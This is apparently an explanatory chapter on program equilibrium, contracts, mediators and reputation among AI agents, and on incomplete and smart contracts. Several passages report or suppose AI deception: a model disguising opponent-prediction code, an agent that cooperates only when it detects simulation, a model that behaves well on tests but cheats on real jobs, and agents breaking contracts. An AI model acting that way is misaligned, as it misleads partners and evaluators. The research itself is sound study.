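The buyer is 100 better off not paying, and the seller is 70 better off not working, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up with nothing, although each could have gained 30. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whether or not the other confesses. Paying and working count as cooperating, and refusing to do so counts as defecting. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone.

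Some theorists have argued that rational players would cooperate anyway. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace this idea to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. The argument is that two perfectly rational players in the same position will make the same choice, so each should cooperate, because both do better when both cooperate than when both defect. This is controversial because a player who expects the other to cooperate still gains by defecting. Programs that can read each other's code have a way to check what the other will do instead of assuming that it reasons the same way.

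### Program equilibrium

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move directly. Each program receives the other's source code and returns either "cooperate" or "defect," and that answer is binding. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs where no player gains by submitting a different one while the others stay the same.

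The simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If the buyer and seller both submit it, each gains 30. If the seller submits anything else, the buyer's CliqueBot doesn't pay, so the seller gets at most 0. A buyer who switches gets no work, so the buyer also gets at most 0. Neither can gain by switching, so a pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium.

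The deal is fragile, however. If the seller adds a comment to its copy, the program behaves as before, but the two texts no longer match and both programs defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that the same thing happens if one side writes its program in C++ and the other in Python. Strangers who want to use CliqueBot have to agree on the exact text beforehand. A program could instead include a list of acceptable partners, but someone would have to decide in advance which programs belong on it.

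### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues replaced the test for identical code with a search for a proof. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so nobody can exploit it.

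Two FairBots cooperate with each other. The buyer's program will pay only if it finds a proof that the seller's will work, and the seller's will work only if it finds a proof that the buyer's will pay. Both programs find a proof, although the circular conditions make it look as though both searches must fail and both programs will defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that they put this puzzle to about 100 computer science students and faculty, and around 95 percent predicted defection.

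The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that, for any statement P, a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only if it can also prove P itself. For most statements this is a limitation, since it stops a proof system from proving its own reliability.

Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots will cooperate with each other. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate." If P has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, so P is true. Anyone can prove this if-then statement from the code, without knowing how the searches will turn out. By Löb's theorem, P must then have a proof, so both programs find it and cooperate.

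In symbols, write □X for "X has a proof," A for "the buyer's program cooperates," and B for "the seller's program cooperates." The argument runs as follows:

1. □B → A, from the buyer's code.
2. □A → B, from the seller's code.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from the first three lines.
5. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

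The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians have a standard way of constructing. Here, C stands for "A and B," and Ψ is the sentence "if Ψ has a proof, then C," or Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → C). If Ψ has a proof, checking that proof gives a proof of □Ψ, and the two together give a proof of C. A proof of C makes both programs cooperate, so C is true. This shows that if Ψ has a proof, then C is true. Ψ states the same thing, so the argument proves Ψ. Since Ψ has a proof, C follows.

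Barasz and colleagues assumed that programs could search through proofs of unlimited length, which no real computer can do. Critch proved a version of the theorem for programs that only search for proofs up to a certain length, and showed that two FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough. The two FairBots don't need to have the same code or even be written in the same programming language.

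Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could do something similar. Two institutions inspect each other's rules and staff, then sign a statement that both will cooperate. The statement comes true because each institution already has a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will. The statement isn't a contract and adds no enforcement.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste because FairBot could gain more by defecting. They designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. A buyer using PrudentBot would take an unconditionally honest seller's work without paying for it. Sellers who expect to meet such buyers do better with FairBot than with unconditional honesty.

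### Programs that trust by default

Löb's theorem can also lead to defection. A more trusting program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Critch and colleagues proved that two such programs defect against each other, even though both cooperate by default. A proof of mutual defection would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both programs find it. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions that expect to become transparent to stop cooperating by default and require evidence that the other side will cooperate.

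They also conjectured that FairBot would exploit the trusting program, but they couldn't prove it. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved it for a specific proof system and checked the result in Lean. The trusting program is FairBot with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout. In their proof system, swapping the two words in a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs' searches either both succeed or both fail. Either way, one program cooperates and the other defects. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. A buyer with the trusting program would pay a FairBot seller 100 and get nothing.

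Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in an exercise that Critch and colleagues had labelled easy, about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will defect." With a high enough limit on proof length, this program defects against everyone, but the published answer was that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that the program will defect is enough to prove the condition that makes it defect. Löb's theorem again implies that it does defect. Specialists misjudged a program of a few lines, so firms shouldn't rely on one without a computer-checked proof of how it behaves.

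Lean can't yet be used to settle whether PrudentBot cooperates with a copy of itself when proofs have a limited length, because the answer depends on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs of consistency must be.

### Cooperating after a simulation

A program can also run the other program to see what it does, but two programs that simply run each other never finish. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that cooperates without running the other program with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs it and copies the result.

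Suppose ε, the chance that a program cooperates outright instead of running the other side's program, is 5 percent. The buyer's program may run the seller's, which may run the buyer's again, and so on until one cooperates outright. This chain is 20 programs long on average. The last program cooperates and all the others copy it, so both sides always cooperate.

A seller whose program never does the work is paid only in the 5 percent of cases where the buyer's program cooperates outright. That seller makes 5 on average, compared with 30 for an honest one. A buyer who never pays makes 6.5 on average. Cheating would be worthwhile for the buyer only if ε were above about 0.23, and for the seller only if ε were above 0.3.

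Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. The programs in effect simulate a long relationship before making a single deal. In the small job, 1 − ε plays the same role as d, the weight that a seller with repeat customers puts on the next period. The seller stays honest if 1 − ε is at least 0.7, the same threshold as for d.

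Programs that simulate their opponents can cooperate with programs that rely on proofs. Oesterheld (2022) examines this compatibility in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. When FairBot meets the simulating program, a proof that FairBot cooperates also proves that the program copying it cooperates. Löb's theorem then implies that both cooperate.

Researchers disagree about whether simulation or proof search takes less computation. Oesterheld argues for simulation, because a program that looks for a proof by trying every possible text in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the proof's length. Critch and colleagues answer that the search doesn't have to be alphabetical. If both programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This only helps when someone has already analysed the other program's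 type.

Simulation becomes harder with three or more players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, explain that a program which must simulate two others starts up to two new simulations, each of which may start two more. At an ε of 5 percent, each simulation leads to 1.9 new ones on average, so the process may never finish. They solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation to run.

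### Too many stable outcomes

Programs that read each other can support far more than simple cooperation. Tennenholtz proved this with a folk theorem, a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a set of average payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if the players can produce those payoffs by some choice of strategies and each player gets at least as much as it could if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In 2010 Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a similar commitment folk theorem for two players who choose devices that respond to each other. They were thinking mainly of commitments between people and institutions, such as legal contracts.

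In the small job, each side can guarantee itself 0 by refusing to deal, so any achievable outcome that leaves neither side below 0 can be stable. For example, both could submit programs under which the seller always works but the buyer pays only 70 percent of the time. The buyer then gains 60 on average and the seller gains nothing. If instead the buyer always pays and the seller works 77 percent of the time, the seller gains about 46 and the buyer gains nothing. The equal split of 30 each is stable, and so is no deal, because two programs that always defect are an equilibrium.

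Reading each other's code can therefore solve the problem of trust, but it leaves the parties to bargain over the terms. If the buyer's program insists on the outcome that gives it 60 and the seller's insists on the one that gives it 46, both defect and get nothing. The parties have to agree on an outcome before they submit their programs, or follow some convention. (The same kind of conditional commitment can also back up a threat.)

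Duclaux and colleagues examined which equilibrium a population of programs would reach. They took eight programs, including FairBot, and a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. In the first of three groups of equilibria, both players always cooperate, and in the second, both always defect. The third group is a single equilibrium in which both cooperate with a probability of 11/18. They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Every simulated population became fully cooperative, whatever its starting mixture. This is encouraging, but these programs had only one way to cooperate, so the simulations involved no disagreement over terms.

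### Language models as players

Since language models can read and write code, researchers can now test program games with AI agents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing how well models predict a program's behaviour from its code. They took 239 existing strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked the models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering correctly 88 percent of the time when the researchers had removed the comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84 percent when they had scrambled nearly every name in the code.

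Current models would probably do better, but a buyer has the harder task of working out how the seller's program will treat the buyer's program, and the seller may have written the code to mislead the buyer.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi-K2, an open-weight Chinese model, write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, both models wrote a new program after seeing the other's previous one, and the two programs played ten rounds with access to each other's current code. In each round, mutual cooperation earned both players 3 points and mutual defection earned them 1, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 5 and the cooperator got 0. The researchers told some models to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and others to deceive their opponent when it helped.

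Models instructed to deceive didn't score much higher than their opponents, although they and the purely self-interested models exploited the cooperative ones to some extent. The researchers also ran a coin-collecting game on a grid. In one match, a deceptive model planned to predict its opponent's next move and disguise the code for this as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic."

The researchers used the average scores to simulate which type would spread through a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mixture. In the coin game, the purely self-interested type always won.

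These results are weaker evidence for program equilibrium than they seem. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models mostly settled on versions of tit for tat, which requires only the history of play. Every game had ten rounds, so a program could reward or punish its opponent without reading any code. A single-round game would be a better test.

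In a smaller experiment, pairs of DeepSeek-V3 models each wrote a program that was supposed to cooperate with similar programs. They couldn't coordinate beforehand, so CliqueBots would almost certainly have failed to match. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated on 85.5 percent of moves. But the researchers' instructions also recommended cooperating at first and falling back on strategies such as tit for tat, so it isn't clear how much comparing code contributed.

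### From short programs to neural networks

The theorems are about programs a few lines long, and Cooper and colleagues note that such proofs may be difficult or impossible for a large neural network. FairBot defects when it can't find a proof, so two AI models that each demanded a proof about the other's weights and couldn't find one would both defect, even if both were honest.

Alternatively, the model can write a short program that makes the decision, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments. The other side then needs to understand only the program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach because one network can't interpret another's weights.

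Programs that read each other's code can enforce a deal if they control everything it depends on. A short program can make a payment or release a finished file, but it can't write a long report. If the seller's program outputs "cooperate" before the work exists, that output is only a promise. If the work is already finished, an escrow program that both sides use can exchange it for the payment more simply. Programs that read each other's code are probably more useful for lasting policies, such as how an agent treats requests from other agents, where there is no single exchange to put in escrow.

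Anyone with a copy of a model can simulate it without understanding its weights. Sellers may not want to hand over a copy, though secure hardware could run both models without revealing either. A more serious problem is that an agent might detect that it is being simulated. Oesterheld's programs can't, because they receive the same input whether or not they are being simulated. An AI agent that can check the date or its bank balance might be able to, and could then cooperate only in simulations.

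The parties may not need complete information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only the probability of facing each possible program. Each program cooperates if the other is likely enough to be one it would cooperate with. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that these probabilities remove.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. When programs required 80 percent confidence and the information was about behaviour, every equilibrium at 47 percent transparency was mutual defection. At 48 percent, full cooperation became stable and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required 50 percent confidence needed 14 percent transparency, while those that required certainty needed full transparency. The sharp threshold depends on the answer to the unsolved problem about consistency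 proofs, but full cooperation is stable at high transparency either way.

Suppose each side can change what its program does without changing what the other side observes. Duclaux and colleagues also proved that, if neither side picks its program at random, the stable outcomes are then the same as if the programs couldn't observe each other. In the small job, that means no work and no payment.

Much of the evidence about neural networks comes from tests, and a seller could train a model to behave well on anything that looks like a test but cheat on real jobs. Attestation wouldn't reveal this, because the same model would be running in both cases. So inspecting each other will help AI agents cooperate only to the extent that such a model is hard to build.

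## Experiments with contracts, mediators and reputation among AI agents

Theorems about cooperation usually assume that players find and follow the best strategy. A language model may instead reject a good contract, sign a bad one or misread the rules, so researchers have begun to test what AI agents do when they can make agreements with each other. In most of these experiments, the software that runs the game also enforces the agreement.

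### How a payment contract changes the best choice

The simplest contract of this kind lets each player defect but requires a player who does so to pay the other. In the small job, when the buyer and seller decide simultaneously whether to pay and whether to work, each does better by defecting. Suppose they first sign a contract under which anyone who defects owes the other 110. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

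| With the contract | Seller works | Seller does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | Buyer +30, seller +30 | Buyer +10, seller −10 |
| Buyer doesn't pay | Buyer +20, seller +40 | Buyer 0, seller 0 |

If the seller works, the buyer now gets 30 by paying and 20 by not paying. If the seller does nothing, the buyer gets 10 by paying and 0 by not paying. Paying is therefore the buyer's best choice whatever the seller does, and working is the seller's best choice for the same reason. Any penalty above 100 has this effect, because neither side can gain more than 100 by defecting. Both also have a reason to sign, since each expects 30 with the contract and nothing without it. (Payments that each side promises alone, without the other's agreement, don't solve the problem.)

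In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) studied such contracts among agents trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards. One agent proposes a set of payments, and the contract takes effect only if all the others accept. The researchers proved that if the proposer has a wide enough choice of contracts, the agents achieve the largest possible combined gain in every subgame perfect equilibrium.

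However, the proposer keeps the whole gain. A seller that could make the only offer for the small job would take the full gain of 60 and leave the buyer no better off than without a deal. If several agents can make proposals, the theorem no longer holds, and some equilibria waste part of the gain.

Christoffersen and colleagues also trained groups of two, four and eight agents. In one game, agents eat apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean, but cleaning earns no reward, so selfish agents don't do it. A contract can give an agent a reward for each piece of waste it removes. Ordinary training did poorly with larger groups, probably because agents had to judge contracts before learning their value. The researchers therefore first trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts, then let them learn which contracts to propose and accept. In the more complex games, these agents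 nearly always did at least as well as a single controller trained to maximise the group's total reward. But the researchers had designed each type of contract by hand, and the agents chose only one number in it.

### Four mechanisms compared

Language models can read the rules of an unfamiliar game, so the same agent can try several mechanisms. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, used this to compare contracts with mediators, reputation and repeated dealings. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning, which they counted as two models. They told each model to maximise its own points and left out the games' names so that it couldn't simply recall a famous answer. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in four games:

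- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Two players face the same kind of choice as the buyer and seller of the small job without a contract.
- **Public goods game.** Three players each decide whether to put a point into a pool. The pool grows by half and everyone gets an equal share, so a contributor gets back only half of its own point.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both score that number. Otherwise both score the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other, so each wants to undercut the other.
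- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

Under repetition, the same players have an 80 percent chance of meeting again after each round and can see the last three rounds. Under reputation, each agent gets a new partner every round and sees that partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows the records of the partner's past partners.

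A mediator chooses moves for any agents that delegate to it. Each agent first designs a mediator by specifying the move it will make for each possible number of delegating agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both agents delegate and defects if only one does. The agents then vote for as many designs as they like, and the design with the most votes is used in the game. Agents also design and vote on contracts this way. Each agent proposes a contract that sets a payment for each possible action, and the winning contract takes effect only if every agent signs it.

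Tewolde and colleagues proved that each mechanism can in principle sustain cooperation. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, a mediator or a contract can make that outcome part of a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller form of reputation can do the same if another round is likely enough. The simpler form of reputation has a weaker guarantee, because its equilibrium may rely on threats that no player would want to carry out.

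The proof uses strategies in which agents follow an agreed plan but return to the bad equilibrium if anyone departs from it. With contracts, the plan is for every agent to propose, approve and sign a particular contract, which requires each agent to pay a large sum to every other agent that cooperates. Each agent signs because refusing would lead to the bad equilibrium.

But the theorem doesn't guarantee that agents will cooperate. If every other agent plans to reject all contracts and defect, an agent gains nothing by doing otherwise, so universal defection is stable too. Theory alone can't determine which outcome real agents will reach.

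### How much cooperation the agents achieved

The table shows what percentage of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, where 0 is the result if everyone defects and 100 is the result if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2.1 |
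| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 | 99.2 |
| Reputation, simpler form | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller form | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 | – |
| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 | 100.0 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 | 99.9 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it reasoned first. Contracts did best on average, but nearly all of their lead over mediators came from the public goods game. Repetition did best in the trust game. A different choice of games could easily have changed the ranking.

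The last column comes from a simulation of people switching to the models that earn most. It starts with equal numbers of all six models, and over 1,000 steps those that earn more than average become more common. With no mechanism, this drives out the models that sometimes cooperate, but with repetition, mediators or contracts, it favours models that use the mechanism well. GPT-4o and Qwen, for instance, often failed to delegate to a good mediator and became rarer.

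The simulation only reuses scores from the original games, so no model learns or looks for new ways to cheat. Still, it suggests that a principal who cares only about money would have reason to choose an agent that cooperates under these mechanisms.

Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run this simulation for reputation because the simulation requires a score for each combination of models. A repeated game between two models produces such a score. Under reputation, an agent changes partners, and its score also depends on what those partners did with everyone else, so the score can't be attributed to any one pairing.

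Reputation worked surprisingly badly. Agents were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising the chance of another round from 70 to 90 percent lowered the simpler form's result from 54 to 32 percent of the possible gain. The calculation for the small job predicts the opposite, since a higher d should make honesty more worthwhile. Showing agents more history also made them less cooperative, possibly because language models handle long records poorly. A marketplace that relies on ratings to keep AI agents honest should therefore test whether its agents respond sensibly to ratings.

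### Whether agents can write good contracts

The agents often wrote contracts that made cooperating at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other players did. This was true of 94 percent of proposals in the public goods game and 81 percent in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder because its two players have different roles. Claude wrote such contracts 83 percent of the time in that game, and the other models did so between 50 and 67 percent of the time.

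Mediators were harder to design for some games than for others. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 percent of the mediator designs made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rates were about 22 percent lower in the other two games.

A group usually needs only one good proposal. In most of the games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70 to 90 percent of the time, and agents accepted the winning contract even more often.

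Contracts also moved money between the agents, and some agents gained much more than others. Gemini without reasoning averaged 114 percent of the gain from full cooperation, which was possible only because other agents paid it, while Claude averaged 56 percent. In the public goods game, Claude earned 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely.

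### What the games take for granted

In *CoopEval*, enforcement is perfect and free. The software records every move and adjusts the scores accordingly, so nobody can hide a breach, dispute it or run out of money. The experiments therefore measure only whether agents can use contracts whose enforcement is guaranteed. The games are also small, with two or three players and at most four basic moves.

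For the small job, someone would have to hold 110 from each side in advance and check whether the seller did the work. If an AI judge decided this, its mistakes would raise the penalty needed, just as they raise the deposit needed in an escrow.

Later experiments drop some of these simplifications. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 bartered three goods for 200 rounds, while a growing number of saboteurs joined the market and cheated on every trade. Each agent could make only one good and needed the other two. Agents could talk freely, and each version of the market added at most one formal mechanism.

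Honest agents earned an average total of 1,556 points with a free mediator that guaranteed the exchange when both sides used it. They earned 1,209 with conversation alone and 1,130 with contracts that imposed a fixed penalty for breach. Agents broke 21 percent of the contracts that came due. Contracts also led to far fewer trades, 2,717 compared with 12,563 under conversation alone, because they took several steps and agents often rejected or ignored them.

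Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so the 7 percent difference between contracts and conversation could be chance. In one of their later runs, saboteurs told to do more damage accidentally raised honest agents' earnings by 14 percent. The mediator's lead is larger, but the mediator could guarantee delivery only because the simulation controlled the goods. A real mediator can hold money or a digital file, but it can't make a seller write a report.

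The form of a contract also matters. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on a board game in which players need each other's coloured chips to reach a goal. Agents could promise to use their own chips for a partner's later moves, but without a contract they broke 32 percent of these promises. The researchers then let agents negotiate contracts, written either as code that moved the chips automatically or in ordinary language that an AI judge interpreted at each move.

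On boards where neither player could finish alone, both players finished in 61 percent of games without a contract, 79 percent with a coded contract and 46 percent with one in ordinary language. The judge was highly accurate, so its mistakes don't explain the low rate with ordinary-language contracts. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of moves, usually too few to finish the game. But agents with ordinary-language contracts proposed half as many extra trades, often because they assumed the contract already covered all they needed.

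### Agents with nothing to hold them to their word

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues removed enforcement and tested newer models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol). A customer and a caterer negotiate a contract in ordinary language, then alternate payments and deliveries for 11 weeks. About 15 percent of the contracts the models negotiated left at least one side worse off, on average, than having no deal. Automatic enforcement would have bound the models to those contracts too.

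Sajja and colleagues tested whether the models would honour prepared contracts. They told each model to maximise its own gain and paired it with a program that kept its side of the deal until the model broke it. The models broke the contract in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the worst record as a customer, typically withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. This is the problem of the last job in Telser's theory, where neither side has future business to lose. Making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't help.

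Telling the models not to break a contract first, or telling them they would deal with the same partner again, reduced breaches to 3–13 percent of games. But it also reduced their earnings, especially when they acted as caterers. A principal who wants the extra profit can leave the instruction out, so trading partners should rely on it only if they can verify the agent's instructions.

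## Unforeseen events and flaws in the contract's code

Even when both parties intend to keep a contract, they can get into trouble if something happens that its terms don't cover. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what to do in every possible situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and writing a clause for each remote possibility would cost more than it is worth.

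When a contract doesn't cover an event, courts often supply the missing term. In Taylor v. Caldwell, an English case from 1863, a music hall burned down before the concerts for which a promoter had hired it. The contract had no clause about fire, so the court treated the hall's survival as an unwritten condition of the deal and excused both sides. In 1990 an Ohio court had to fill a gap in a contract whose price depended on a list that was no longer published. If a contract written as code lost its price feed, it would have no price to use.

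Some firms may still prefer the program. In *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, Holden and Malani (2019) imagine a seller who must pay 150 if it fails to deliver, and whose factory is then destroyed by a hurricane. One court might excuse the seller and another might enforce the contract as written, but a program would always take the 150. Holden and Malani count this predictability as a benefit because the parties can test the code beforehand under many conditions, though testing helps only with events the parties think of.

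### Reopening the price after the work is done

Suppose the small job is custom work that nobody else wants, and the buyer has agreed to pay 100 on delivery. Once the seller has spent 70, the buyer can offer 40 instead, which is called a hold-up. Refusing wouldn't recover any of the 70, and suing over such a small sum isn't worthwhile, so the seller does better to take the 40 and lose 30.

Even a buyer with fairly moderate demands can ruin the deal this way. The finished work is worth 130 to the buyer and nothing to anyone else, so if the two sides renegotiate and split that value equally, the price will be 65. A seller who foresees this expects to lose 5 and won't start the work.

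Holden and Malani show the same effect when both sides can invest. In their hypothetical example, Apple buys glass from Corning. Apple can spend $5 to raise the glass's value to it from $32 to $40, and Corning can spend $5 to cut its cost from $16 to $10. If both invest, they gain a net $20 between them, compared with $16 if neither does. But if they renegotiate the price afterwards and split each improvement equally, Apple gets back only $4 of its $5 and Corning only $3, so neither invests.

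Courts could prevent this by refusing to enforce any change to a contract, but some changes are sensible responses to new conditions. In the classic American case, the Alaska Packers Association hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 each for the season, plus two cents a salmon. Once in Alaska, the men refused to fish for less than $100 plus the two cents. The trial court sided with the fishermen and the appeals court with the company. Holden and Malani note that some facts pointed to a hold-up, while others suggested that the men had an honest complaint about their nets.

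The parties can instead fix the rules of any later bargaining in advance. In one scheme, Apple may make a single final offer, and Corning may either accept it or insist on a default trade. Under the default, Apple pays $23.33 and Corning delivers the glass with a probability of five sixths. Corning's investment would save it $6 on a completed trade, or $5 on average under the default, which just covers the cost of investing. A slightly better default would give Corning a positive reason to invest. Apple's final offer only has to leave Corning as well off as the default would, so Apple keeps the full $8 from its own investment. Both companies therefore invest.

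The scheme fails if Apple can make a second offer after Corning rejects the first. A large penalty for making a second offer would help, but courts often refuse to enforce penalties that exceed the actual harm. Paying the penalty to Corning would also distort Corning's incentives, and if the money went to an outsider instead, Apple and Corning would both gain by agreeing to cancel the penalty.

Holden and Malani argue that a smart contract can supply the commitment that courts don't. The code would send Apple's penalty to accounts that any stranger could empty, so neither the two companies nor a judge could get it back. If a court later ordered Corning to compensate Apple, the code could raise the penalty by the same amount. (Both economists had worked as consultants to a blockchain startup, and Malani was advising another blockchain company.)

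The argument works in theory, but it requires a program that can detect a second offer, even one made in conversation. Holden and Malani acknowledge this difficulty, and also that the parties need enough money to cover the penalties, that the code would punish an offer sent by mistake, and that schemes of this kind can break down if the parties disagree even slightly about what the goods are worth.

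The small job needs a simpler arrangement. If a program holds the 100 and can test the work itself, the buyer can't threaten to withhold payment, because the program pays for work that passes the test regardless of what the buyer wants. If payment depends on the buyer's confirmation, the buyer can still make that threat, as in the double-deposit escrow.

### When the job loses its value

A program that guarantees the seller's price does so even when the two sides together would be better off stopping. Suppose the job costs the seller 70 to complete. After the seller has spent 20, the buyer's plans change, and the finished job is now worth only 20. Finishing would cost another 50 to produce something worth 20, a loss of 30. But the program still pays 100 for finished work, so the seller gains 50 by completing it.

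| What happens | Buyer's gain or loss | Seller's gain or loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller finishes and gets 100 | −80 | +30 | −50 |
| Seller stops and gets nothing | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Seller stops and gets 65 | −65 | +45 | −20 |

Both sides prefer the last row to the first, and would do so for any payment between 50 and 80. If nobody can amend the code, however, the buyer has to pay the 65 separately, and whichever side acts first has to trust the other. This is the same commitment problem the parties used the program to avoid. If the buyer pays first, the seller can still spend 50 to finish the work and collect the 100 as well. If the seller stops first, the buyer can wait for its refund and pay nothing.

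Holden and Malani advise locking in the original terms only if hold-up is likely to cost more than inflexibility. If the job has a 10 percent chance of losing its value in this way, a locked contract produces an average total gain of 49, compared with 52 for a contract that the parties could always stop at the right moment. That loss of 3 is small if the seller would otherwise refuse the job for fear of a hold-up. But the buyer bears the whole risk, so at a price of 100 it will sign only if the chance of the job losing its value is below about 27 percent.

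Sklaroff argued in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (2017) that ordinary contracts save money because they are loose. One kind of looseness is vague wording. A firm hiring a sales agent can ask for "commercially reasonable efforts" instead of listing every call the agent must make, and leave a court to decide later what the phrase means.

Contracts can also be flexible in how they are enforced. Sklaroff imagines a vendor who delivers poor goods and makes up for it by giving the customer 60 more days to pay. With a written contract, the two can agree on this over the phone, but with a smart contract they have to write a new program unless the old one already included the option. Including it means paying in advance to negotiate and draft a term they may never need.

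A dispute between two blockchain companies, Ripple and R3, illustrates the first point. R3 agreed to help Ripple and to negotiate in good faith over a longer partnership, and in return received an option to buy 5 billion units of Ripple's currency at $0.0085 each. The price rose to about $0.20, making the option worth around $1 billion, and Ripple sued, alleging that R3 hadn't kept the agreement. A smart contract could have let R3 collect the currency at once. Sklaroff doubts that Ripple would have signed one, because no code could define good faith.

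Sklaroff's argument is weaker now than in 2017, because an AI judge can apply a phrase like "commercially reasonable efforts," though it will make mistakes. Sklaroff also wrote mainly about anonymous strangers on open blockchains. Firms that know each other can put a smart contract inside an ordinary written agreement and keep the vague terms in the written part.

### Letting people change the contract

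The simplest remedy is to let the parties amend the program if both sign. In the example above, they could release 65 to the seller and 35 to the buyer, and the contract would end. The buyer can't use this to force the price down, because a seller who refuses to sign can still finish the work and collect 100. But the seller could threaten to stop halfway unless the buyer agrees to pay 125. This may be a bluff, since the seller would lose money by stopping, but a buyer with customers waiting might not want to risk a delay. Amendment by consent also fails when one side profits from a gap in the contract. For example, a buyer who is due 150 because of a hurricane has no reason to give up that money.

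A pause clause lets a named person freeze the program while people work out what to do. A pause can stop a theft in progress, but also an honest payment. A buyer with the power to pause could freeze the seller's 100 for months and then offer to end the freeze if the seller settles for 60, which would be another hold-up.

Some contracts instead appoint an arbiter, which may be a person or an AI judge. The parties then need to consider how often the arbiter makes mistakes and whether anyone could bribe it. They can limit the damage by restricting its choices, for example by letting it divide the 100 only between buyer and seller. All these remedies bring back the human or AI discretion that the program was supposed to replace, but a well-drafted clause can narrowly limit that discretion.

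### Whether AI can fill the gaps

AI agents could make contracts more complete by drafting clauses for many more situations with little effort. But the models that Sajja and colleagues tested on catering contracts left out clauses for problems such as a short delivery, although the best possible contracts with such clauses were worth more to the parties and no harder to keep. When the researchers told the models to include such clauses, they did, but the contracts became hardly more complete or easier to fulfil. In one of the most unpredictable settings, only three of nine pairings of models negotiated contracts that left both sides better off on average.

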